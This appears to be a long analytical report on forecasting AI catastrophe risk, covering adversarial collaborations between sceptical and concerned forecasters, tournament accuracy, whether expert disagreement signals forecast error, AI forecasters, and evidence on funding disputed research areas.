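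A crux can remove much of a disagreement even when people are far apart. Alice and Bob's crux would remove 40% of their disagreement, and the researchers construct another pair, with estimates of 1% and 40%, whose crux would remove more than 99%. Such pairs disagree about whether an event will happen but agree about what it would mean. The real participants either disagreed about both or failed to find the right event.

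As of December 2026, the dangerous-capabilities question has four years left. It could resolve as "yes" at any time, but it can't resolve as "no" before the end of 2030. A "yes" requires all three abilities, shown in real conditions or in tests that closely simulate them. The evaluators decide what counts as "effective", and the wording gives them a lot of room. A model that starts a second copy of itself on a computer it already controls and a model that breaks into a guarded data centre could both be said to replicate, though the second is much harder and more alarming. One sceptic pointed out that the question might only barely resolve as "yes".

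How the evidence emerged would also matter. Some concerned participants said a "yes" would worry them because it would mean dangerous AI was closer. Others would find it slightly reassuring that evaluators were good enough to catch the problem in time. Participants made all these forecasts in the spring of 2023, when GPT-4 was new. Asking the same 22 people again would be a cheap way to find out whether the evidence since then has changed their views as they predicted.

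### Questions that would drive people apart

The most divergent question was whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The middle pair were Riley, a concerned participant whose own estimate was 30%, and Claire, a sceptic whose estimate was 0.0000001%. Riley gave a "yes" a 20% chance and would move to 15% if it happened or 33.8% if it didn't. Claire gave a "yes" a 1% chance and wouldn't change her estimate either way. Since both expected a "no", the most likely result is that Riley becomes more worried, Claire's estimate stays the same and the gap between them grows from 30 points to about 34.

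A theoretical solution to alignment would be divergent for a similar reason. The median participant in each group gave it a 5% chance of arriving by 2030. If it arrived, the concerned group's median would drop to 2%, and most of the gap would disappear. But in the other 95% of cases, the concerned participants would become slightly more worried, while the typical sceptic's view wouldn't change.

It would be a mistake to avoid alignment research for that reason. The value of discrimination measures how much an answer would help people agree, but research on AI risk is meant to prevent harm. By the concerned group's forecasts, solving alignment would remove more than nine tenths of the risk. A funder who believed those forecasts would want to pay for the attempt even if a failure deepened the disagreement.

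Another question that strongly divided the groups was whether global economic output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median probability was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. But participants disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely and four saw no effect. Some took explosive growth as proof that people had learned to control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was near. Settling the economic question would not resolve that dispute, so it might be better to work out first which of the two readings is right.

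### How far to trust the rankings

With only eleven people on each side, chance could easily have affected the order of the cruxes. To find out how much, the researchers repeatedly drew groups of eleven from the original eleven, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and ranked the questions by value of information each time. For the concerned group, the questions about economic growth and alignment researchers stayed near the top in almost every draw. For the sceptics, the question about superforecasters beat any given rival in about 75% of draws, but much of the order further down was noise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* package contains the forecasts and code needed to repeat the analysis.

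Resampling the same people can't correct errors in their forecasts, and some of those errors look large. One question asked whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second one bigger, with at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe if this happened was 37% after ten minutes' thought but 17% after an hour. The later figure was below their starting point, so the disasters would now lower their forecast instead of raising it. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The figures of 5% and 10% for each person's best crux are also likely to be too high, because picking the highest of 37 rough scores tends to favor overestimates.

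People may also be poor judges of what will change their minds. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies wouldn't affect their forecasts much. Yet during those two months, a few of them lowered their forecasts substantially because policymakers had begun to pay attention. If experts can't predict how they will react to events a few weeks away, a ranking of cruxes for 2030 is a rough guide at best.

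Participants also considered only one crux at a time. Two cruxes that each close 5% of a disagreement might close about 10% together if they are unrelated, but only about 5% if they nearly always have the same answer. Researchers on the institute's Conditional Trees project instead use AI experts' forecasts to build a tree of conditional probabilities, in which the chance of a later event depends on what happened earlier, and they look for the tree most informative about AI risk. This handles related events better than a flat list, but an informative tree needn't bring opponents closer to agreement, as the question about alignment researchers shows. The two methods work best together, and the organisers of the 2023 collaboration did consider cruxes that experts had proposed for Conditional Trees.

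### What near-term questions leave out

Most of the disagreement would survive any of these answers, and part of the reason is timing. The researchers asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The median forecasts were:

| When one of these outcomes first becomes a reality | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
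| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

(These are medians of separate answers, so the columns don't add up to 100%.)

Over a thousand years, the two groups' forecasts look surprisingly alike. Both groups also agreed that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Sceptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, and that robots would lag behind software.

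This agreement is weaker than it looks, because it depends on combining extinction with milder disasters and on forecasts centuries ahead, which nobody has shown they can make well. The sceptics' median probability that AI deliberately causes extinction by 2100 was 0.02%, while the other group's was 12%. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were still 1% and 32%, so the dispute was not only about whether a few people would survive. The timing matters a great deal for research because, if the sceptics are right, much of the work on preventing a catastrophe could wait for people who know far more about the systems involved.

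The groups also reasoned differently about matters that have little to do with AI. Sceptics tended to list everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are five such steps and each has a 30% chance, the risk is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Concerned participants tended to list everything that would have to go right. If survival needs five things and each is 90% likely, the risk is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. (The numbers are invented, but one concerned participant described the two styles this way.) Both calculations are correct, but it is hard to decide which list describes the world. Sceptics also started from how slowly the world usually changes, while concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. Research can test single steps on either list, but no forecasting question for 2030 will show which starting point was right.

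### What happened when scientists tried it

Scientists' experience with adversarial collaboration in other disputes suggests that modest results are normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports responses from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects, mostly in the behavioural sciences. When asked whether either side had changed its beliefs, about 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Often, the two sides had learned when each theory holds rather than which one was true.

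No one said the results had favoured the other side more than their own, and five thought their opponents had changed their views too little given the evidence. Even so, 27 of the 29 would do it again, nine of them with reservations. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought it produced better research.

The true record is probably worse, because Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people and none of those who replied had abandoned a collaboration. Asking people whether beliefs changed is also a weak test of whether a dispute came closer to being settled. In the AI project, 15 of the 22 participants revised their forecasts for reasons other than a typing error, so most could truthfully have reported a change even though the two groups hardly converged.

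The comparison is a little unfair to the AI project, because the scientists usually ran new experiments together, while the AI participants had only arguments, existing evidence and each other's forecasts. In a closer equivalent, a sceptic and a concerned researcher would design an evaluation of dangerous capabilities together, write down the results each expects, and then run it.

A test can be fair to both sides and still miss their main disagreement. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this problem in INTREPID, a collaboration between supporters of rival theories of consciousness. To tell the theories apart, the researchers need experiments for which every theory makes a prediction. But one theory may make a confident prediction where the others need extra assumptions to make any, and the search for common ground can lead to tests of side issues. Some of the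 AI cruxes had the same weakness. Whether the US economy grows by at least 4% a year until 2030 is easy to check, but the answer wouldn't change either group's median forecast of catastrophe.

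## Do experts disagree most where forecasts turn out most wrong?

Experts don't reliably disagree most where forecasts turn out most wrong. If disagreement reflects what a field doesn't know, experts should be furthest apart on the questions they later get wrong. Some AI forecasts whose outcomes are now known fit that pattern. In other cases, including one of the worst misses, the two groups of forecasters were fairly close together, and both expected much slower progress than occurred. Nobody can yet test the pattern on the questions that divide experts most, such as whether AI will cause human extinction, because their outcomes are still unknown.

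### The 2022 tournament

The longest record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other threats to humanity answered questions with deadlines from about two years away to 2100. They explained their reasons, argued in teams and revised their forecasts. To encourage care on the distant questions, the institute also paid bonuses for persuasive reasons and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

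As noted earlier, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI, measured in percentage points, and least about nuclear war. Yet when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, so the eightfold gap in probability made little difference to that decision.

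Whether participants agreed about near-term AI progress depends on how we divide them. The institute reports "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 short-run indicators between the people most and least concerned about AI risk. Experts and superforecasters agreed less. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, notes that these two groups disagreed more about AI than about other subjects. The median superforecaster expected an advanced AI system, defined by four tests of ability, in 2060, and the median AI expert expected it in 2046. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while AI experts gave 9%. (Only five AI experts answered that question.)

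*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how worried other participants would be. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when their forecasts won't soon be checked against results.

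If that is right, forecasters disagree widely on questions where they get no feedback, which aren't necessarily the questions they know least about. The worried participants can reasonably reply that if AI becomes dangerous only once it is very capable, a correct forecaster would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The tournament's results are consistent with both explanations.

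Some of the gap may also arise because people find it hard to express small probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude. Superforecasters have more practice with probabilities and are probably harder to sway. But Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, concedes in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

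### What both groups missed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

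Both groups underestimated AI. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve. The last two columns compare the groups by points and by odds:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 23.4 points | 3.1 |
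| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 17.8 points | 4.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 12.1 points | 2.7 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 6.3 points | 4.0 |

The rows run from the smallest surprise to the largest, and the gap between the two groups, in points, shrinks at every step. A funder who ranked these questions by that gap would have put the Olympiad last, although both groups were most wrong about it. This is partly because two groups can't be many points apart when both their forecasts are close to zero. Measured by odds, the gap shows no clear relation to the surprise. Four questions are too few to settle whether experts disagree most where forecasts turn out most wrong, especially since the same advances in AI probably drove all four results.

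Forecasts about the Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, show that two groups can disagree and still make mostly the same error. The median superforecaster expected AI to win gold in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The two medians were five years apart, but their midpoint was seven and a half years too late.

The formula behind the benefit of averaging lets us divide the blame. The squared errors are 10² = 100 and 5² = 25, which average 62.5. Of this, 7.5² = 56.25 is the error of the midpoint, which the groups shared, and 2.5² = 6.25 comes from their disagreement. Disagreement therefore accounts for 10% of the squared error. The same calculation works for two climate technologies, where both groups expected too much progress instead of too little:

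| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome | Gap between groups | Error of midpoint | Disagreement's share of squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins Olympiad gold | 2035 | 2030 | 2025 | 5 years | 7.5 years | 10% |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg | $1.00 | $3.50 | 2% |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.28 million tonnes | 0.45 million tonnes | 9% |

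The institute chose to highlight these misses, so we should expect large shared errors among them. The calculation also uses only the two groups' medians, and individuals within each group will have differed by more. Many of their individual errors cancelled out, so the median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But averaging can't remove an error that everybody makes, and the spread of their answers doesn't reveal it either.

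The scoring also did not show funders whom to believe about extinction, because the institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their views on long-term risk. The experts did better on the four AI results, giving them an average probability of 24.6% against the superforecasters' 9.7%. This is only weak evidence in favour of the group that worries more about AI, since someone can be right about maths benchmarks and wrong about whether AI will kill everybody. The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030.

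### Later forecasts were too slow as well

The institute now surveys experts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that began in June 2025, with 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The institute ties part of participants' pay to their accuracy.

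On many questions, each person gives a median forecast plus 25th and 75th percentiles, which show how unsure that person is. Murphy and colleagues can therefore separate individual doubt from disagreement. Across all such questions in the first three surveys, disagreement made up 51% of the total variation and individual doubt the other 49%. Disagreement's share was 59% for sales of AI-discovered drugs in 2030 and 47% for self-driving taxi trips that year. If the share stays near half on most questions, ranking them by disagreement will give much the same order as ranking them by total variation. Neither ranking includes dangers or advances that few of the experts considered.

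The panel's forecasts offer some support for treating wide disagreement as a warning of forecast error. In 2025 the panel forecast AI's score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a maths PhD student several days. AI scored 19% at the time. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, a quarter expected 60% or less, and about 23% expected at least 90%. A funder could have seen from this spread that the question was unsettled. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI had already reached 94% by September 2026, a higher score than about three quarters of the experts had expected by the end of 2030.

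The experts also disagreed about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems of which people had solved only one. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help solve one by 2030. A quarter of experts gave 10% or less, and a quarter gave 50% or more. In September 2026, as Todd notes, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. The spread of forecasts was useful here because it showed that a substantial minority thought the outcome quite likely, which an average alone would have hidden.

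On another test, the groups' agreement gave no warning. METR measures how long a software task AI can complete with 80% success, where length means the time a skilled person would need. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest such task by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The starting point was 1.5 hours. Before the survey had even closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, with more than seven months of the year to go. The three groups were within half an hour of each other, and all of them had probably forecast too little. (Individuals may have differed much more than the medians.)

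In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer who had joined the panel, scored 18 months of forecasts from several sources. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Some of the misses were very large. In December 2024, for example, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem of the Millennium kind in about 2054. Other misses were modest. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

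Todd chose the forecasts he scored, and several concern the same burst of progress, so they aren't a random sample of expert judgement. He also reports that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect little effect on employment or economic output so far. Still, when most errors are in the same direction, how much forecasters disagree is a poor guide to how wrong any of them is.

The panel has since raised its expectations. In spring 2026 participants again rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, narrowing the gap from 0.36 to 0.17. On some questions the order has reversed. Superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks in 2028 and experts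 in 2030, although in 2022 superforecasters generally expected slower progress than experts did.

A funder who tracked the spread of forecasts would conclude that the question had become more settled. That may be right, since both groups had seen the same evidence. But both groups may have revised their forecasts too little, as they seem to have done with METR's test in the same survey.

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of the spread of forecasts with the size of their errors. The institute has the data to start one. For each resolved question, it could express both in comparable units and check whether the widest spreads went with the largest errors. It would have to treat the AI benchmark questions as a cluster, because one unexpectedly good model can make several forecasts wrong at once.

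### Why agreement can mislead

Economists have worked on this problem for decades, because disagreement among forecasters is easier to measure than uncertainty. In *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros (1987) used an American survey in which forecasters gave both a single figure and probabilities for a range of outcomes. They compared the spread of the single figures with the uncertainty each forecaster expressed. The spread tended to be smaller, so disagreement alone would have made the forecasters seem surer than they were.

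Later studies of inflation forecasts differ on whether disagreement is a good proxy for uncertainty. Paolo Giordani and Paul Söderlind (2003), in *Inflation Forecast Uncertainty*, found it a better proxy than earlier studies had suggested. Robert Rich and Joseph Tracy (2010), who matched forecasters' single-figure predictions with the probabilities they gave, found only mixed support for using it as one. These studies mostly test whether disagreement tracks the uncertainty forecasters report, and Giordani and Söderlind concluded that forecasters reported too little.

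Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng (2010) explain when disagreement should be a good guide to uncertainty. As noted in the discussion of experts as a committee, they split uncertainty into disagreement and shocks common to all forecasters. Suppose each forecaster's error is the sum of a shared error and a personal one, which are independent and average zero. If the shared error has a standard deviation of 3 in a turbulent period and the personal error has a standard deviation of 1, a forecaster's expected squared error is 3² + 1² = 10, but the variance among forecasters is only about 1. If the standard deviation of the shared error falls to 0.5 in a calm period, the expected squared error falls to 1.25, but the variance among forecasters is still about 1. Disagreement therefore reflects a tenth of the uncertainty in the turbulent period and most of it in the calm one.

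A funder who saw only the spread of forecasts couldn't tell the calm period from the turbulent one. AI forecasts look more like those from the turbulent period. Participants in the 2022 tournament stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the progress that followed proved most of them wrong in the same direction.

Economists also usually ask an easier question than a funder does. They ask whether a rise in disagreement about inflation from one year to the next means a rise in uncertainty about inflation. A funder wants to compare disagreement about different risks, such as cyberattacks and misaligned AI. If common shocks matter more for one risk than for the other, the more disputed risk could easily be the less uncertain one. This problem would remain even if disagreement tracked uncertainty about inflation well over time.

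### What AI forecasters could add

AI systems now forecast ordinary events at least as well as the best people. In July 2026, a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that specialised systems are only about six months ahead of general-purpose models. AI forecasters could save funders a lot of work, because estimating the value of a research question takes many forecasts. A funder needs to know how likely each answer is, how likely harm would be given each answer, and how much each possible action would help.

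Human forecasts show how the calculation would work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The estimate is 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030, 10% if it is rapid, and 5% with no assumption about progress. In the panel's 2025 survey, experts gave slow progress an average probability of 28%.

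A safeguard that costs 3 and fully averts a loss of 100 is worth buying when the risk is above 3%. At 5%, the funder buys it. If the funder learned that progress will be slow, the risk would be 2%, and going without the safeguard would save 3 but add an expected loss of 2, for a net gain of 1. In the other scenarios the funder would still buy, as long as the risk under moderate progress is above 3% (the other figures imply about 4.4%). Slow progress has a probability of 0.28, so learning which scenario lies ahead is worth 0.28 × 1 = 0.28. If the safeguard cost 1 or 15, this knowledge would be worth nothing, because the funder would make the same choice in every scenario. The example only illustrates the method, because it combines medians and averages from surveys a year apart. The calculation does not require a measure of how much the experts disagree.

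AI systems did significantly worse on this sort of conditional forecast than on ordinary questions when the institute tested them about a year before Alexander wrote, in November 2026. The specialists Alexander consulted expected steady improvement but thought AI still trailed top superforecasters. New results should arrive within months.

Even a good conditional forecast may not show what an action would achieve. Suppose catastrophe is more likely in futures where governments pass strict AI laws. The laws might be harmful, or governments might have passed them in response to frightening incidents. A funder can use the forecast to predict danger, but needs to know the laws' effect when deciding whether to campaign for them.

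AI systems could help by forecasting outcomes under many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel. The institute is testing how well models separate causes from correlations in Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position with one thing changed. Researchers can't replay real policy decisions this way, so success in the game would be encouraging but wouldn't prove that the method works on policy.

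AI forecasters, like human ones, have underestimated AI progress. According to Alexander, in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI published a solution to one within months. This fits a long run of such underestimates, though one event at 5% doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad.

The Forecasting Research Institute already publishes AI forecasts of catastrophe. In its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median forecast from four models is a 6% chance that AI will cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Human experts gave 2% to a similar question. The models' forecasts range from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. When the forecasts assumed faster progress in AI capabilities over the next six months, the estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to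 about 0.67%.

The fivefold range in the four models' estimates is not a reliable measure of how uncertain the risk is. Two of the models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all four were trained on much of the same text, probably including published forecasts by human experts, so they could easily make the same mistake. If all four estimates had been 6%, that would have been weak evidence that 6% was right. The predictions of the robot models that did not account for a slippery floor grew closer together as their errors increased.

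A wide range is harder to dismiss because it shows that at least some of the models are wrong. But the range may reflect differences in how companies train their models to handle small probabilities, rather than a dispute that research could settle. The institute could check by giving the models the same evidence and asking which findings would change their estimates, as it did with people in the follow-up collaboration.

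Researchers could also use AI forecasters to run the missing test of whether forecasters disagree most where their average forecast is most wrong, because models can answer thousands of questions that resolve within weeks. If the models do show this pattern, their disagreement would be a useful warning of error on short-run questions. The result would be weaker evidence about human experts, and weaker still about extinction, where no answers are available to check.

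## Are disputed research areas more tractable?

There is no good evidence that disputed research areas are more tractable than others. In a survey that asked AI experts about tractability and reported where they disagreed, the most disputed areas were rated slightly less tractable than average. Studies of grants and scientific papers give mixed results on whether divided reviewers are a good sign. Some of the disagreement comes from hasty reading and chance rather than the research itself.

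### A survey of research areas

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the survey in May 2025. O'Brien and colleagues divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas in 20 categories. They invited 515 researchers, many of them lead authors of important papers in those areas, and 53 took part. Each chose one or more categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them.

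The experts rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that investing about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

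O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average ratings for importance and tractability to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. Research on how new abilities emerge as models grow came first, with 5 × 4.25 = 21.25, but only three people had rated its importance and four its tractability. They left 29 areas out of the ranking because those had even fewer ratings. That removed every area in fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, and left 76.

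### Agreement near the top of the list

For 15 of the 76 areas, O'Brien and colleagues also give the variance of the ratings. These are the five areas with the most agreement and the ten with the most disagreement, judged by the average of the variances for importance and tractability. That is too few to calculate how disagreement and tractability are related across the whole list, but the two groups do look different. The table runs from the least disputed area to the most disputed:

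| Research area | Tractability raters | Variance of tractability ratings | Mean tractability | Rank for promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden abilities | 16 | 0.20 | 4.25 | 6 |
| Multi-agent security | 6 | 0.40 | 4.00 | 8 |
| Validating interpretability methods | 7 | 0.33 | 4.00 | 13 |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 15 | 0.46 | 4.20 | 14 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 0.44 | 4.22 | 4 |
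| Chips that compute on encrypted data | 7 | 1.33 | 3.00 | 61 |
| Robustness to underspecification | 6 | 1.87 | 3.67 | 26 |
| Causal incentives | 10 | 2.32 | 2.90 | 71 |
| Interpretability foundations | 7 | 1.29 | 3.43 | 55 |
| Monitoring built into hardware | 6 | 1.90 | 3.50 | 49 |
| Tamper-proofing | 7 | 1.95 | 3.57 | 48 |
| Limiting models' harmful abilities | 5 | 2.70 | 2.80 | 62 |
| Datacentre security | 7 | 2.29 | 3.43 | 34 |
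| Feature and circuit analysis | 6 | 2.17 | 3.17 | 60 |
| Verifiable and robust architectures | 12 | 2.97 | 3.33 | 45 |

The five areas of agreement average 4.13 for tractability, and each scores at least 4. The ten disputed areas average 3.28, and none scores above 3.67. O'Brien and colleagues write that four of the five areas of agreement are among the 15 most promising, but in their full results all five are.

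The disputed areas' average tractability is only a quarter of a point below the 3.53 average for all 76 areas, while the areas of agreement are 0.6 above it. Agreement therefore seems to be a better sign of high tractability than disagreement is of low tractability, which makes the case against funding disputed areas weaker than it looks when the two groups are compared only with each other. Within the disputed group, areas with a higher variance in tractability ratings tended to have lower means (a rank correlation of about −0.47), but with only ten areas this could easily be chance.

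The areas of agreement mostly concern evaluation, monitoring and detection, where O'Brien and colleagues see clear objectives and ways to reach them. A team with two years and $10 million can probably build a better test. Experts disagreed most about putting safety mechanisms into practice, securing hardware and infrastructure, and theoretical foundations.

The most disputed area is building AI systems whose safety people can formally verify. Only one set of tractability ratings fits its mean and variance: five 5s, one 4, two 3s, one 2 and three 1s. Five of the twelve experts strongly agreed that $10 million would bring significant progress, and three strongly disagreed. For detecting hidden abilities, the only possible set is four 5s and twelve 4s, so all sixteen experts agreed or strongly agreed.

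A research area can be hard to make progress in without being disputed. Experts rated access control, which protects a model from theft and misuse, 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, the largest gap in the survey. None of the nine areas with the largest gaps, including access control, is among the ten most disputed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that many of these areas need larger programmes lasting several years. Experts can agree that $10 million would achieve little in an area, so a funder could not learn this from the spread of their ratings.

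### Why the survey is weak evidence

With so few raters, chance can make an area look disputed. Suppose the true variance of experts' opinions were 1 in every area. If seven experts rated each area, and their answers roughly followed a bell curve, the measured variance would fall between 0.27 and 2.1 in nine areas out of ten. Most variances in the table are within that range. The results for hidden abilities and verifiable architectures are more reliable, because 16 and 12 people rated them and their variances differ by a factor of 15.

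The disputed areas aren't independent either. Four of the ten are in hardware and infrastructure security, although O'Brien and colleagues count three. No more than seven people rated any of the four, and they were probably much the same people each time, so one pessimistic rater could make a whole category look disputed.

Experts also chose which categories to rate, and many will have chosen their own field, so they were judging whether it would make good use of another $10 million. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether people favoured their own work, but 52 of the 53 experts rated at least one area as both important and tractable. If experts tend to rate their own fields generously, then when they agree, they will usually agree that a field is promising. The ceiling effect adds to this, since ratings that average above 4 have little room to spread upwards.

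The bigger problem is that tractability ratings are predictions, and nobody has checked them against progress. For example, all 16 raters were optimistic about detecting hidden abilities. Yet one respondent warned that it might be feasible to find abilities researchers already suspect, but much harder to find ones they haven't thought of. The raters could therefore be right about suspected abilities but too optimistic about the others, which matter more.

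### Do disputed projects do better?

There is a respectable argument for favoring research that experts disagree about. Alice Wu and Jordan Dworkin of the Federation of American Scientists point out that a small number of research projects have an outsized impact. Their paper, *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, therefore uses a scale from 1 to 10 on which each extra point means twice the impact. If two reviewers both give a proposal a 6, its expected impact is 2⁶ = 64. If they give another proposal a 4 and an 8, and each reviewer is equally likely to be right, its expected impact is (2⁴ + 2⁸) ÷ 2 = 136. The disputed proposal has more than twice the expected impact, although both have an average score of 6.

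If this is how research works, disputed projects should have better results on average and vary more, with many failures and a few great successes. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* found neither pattern in 227 biomedical grants. The grants were selected from 2,063 applications made between 1999 and 2006, and a median of ten reviewers scored each one. The funded projects led to 805 publications with about 20,000 citations. Barnett and colleagues adjusted the citation counts for field and year, then tested whether they were related to the reviewers' scores.

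The applications with the best average scores earned about twice the normal number of citations for the field. The coefficient for the standard deviation of the scores was 0.7, with a 95% interval from −1.3 to 2.7, and the coefficient for the range was −0.1, with an interval from −1.0 to 0.8. Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with a small effect in either direction. Citation counts weren't more variable for disputed projects either. If anything, the middle half of the counts were slightly closer together when reviewers disagreed more.

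This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. A third of the grants earned no citations, while one earned 104 times the normal number and the next most cited earned 34 times. If most of the benefit comes from projects this rare, 227 grants are too few to show which kind of proposal produces them. Average scores are also only a rough guide. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, an earlier analysis of the same grants, found that applications with similar scores earned very different numbers of citations.

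Evidence from AI research suggests the opposite. In *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2021) studied submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes its reviews. For 2017 to 2019, they counted citations of 1,183 accepted papers and 1,027 rejected ones that had appeared elsewhere. Highly cited papers were more likely to have received widely differing review scores. Including rejected papers gives this study an important advantage over the grant study.

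However, Wang and colleagues only compared average citations between groups of papers with different score variances, without a statistical test or any adjustment for the average score. Papers with very low averages tend to earn few citations, and their scores can't vary much because they are near the bottom of the scale, so the groups with little disagreement will contain many of the weakest papers. A fair test would compare papers with the same average score but different amounts of disagreement. Wang and colleagues also counted citations in January 2020, less than a year after the 2019 conference, so the result partly reflects which papers attracted attention quickly.

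Studies that look only at accepted papers have another problem, because disagreement affects which papers get in. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that papers with high or borderline average scores were less likely to be accepted when their scores varied more. Papers with low averages were slightly more likely to be accepted, as a single supportive reviewer can help them. The relationships were weak outside the high-scoring group, with rank correlations of −0.105 among 9,549 borderline papers and 0.086 among 7,255 low-scoring ones. If disputed borderline papers need some extra merit to get in, those accepted will be better than their scores suggest. Their later citations would then make disagreement look more useful than it is.

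This makes *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (2026) harder to interpret. Among accepted papers, those whose reviewers expressed stronger opinions were more likely to have a dissenting reviewer, and they also earned more citations later. Strong opinions can be correlated with both dissent and citations even if dissent and citations are unrelated, so these findings don't show that papers with dissenters earn more citations. An ambitious paper might get more thorough reviews, and thorough reviewers find more to argue about.

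### When someone backs the disputed proposal

The most encouraging evidence comes from ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds risky energy technology. Outside experts review every full proposal, but a programme director recommends which ones to fund and can ignore the scores. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examined the agency's proposals from 2009 to 2015. About half of the projects the agency funded had low review scores and would have been rejected under ordinary peer review. Directors were more likely to choose a proposal when reviewers disagreed about it, especially if at least one reviewer championed it.

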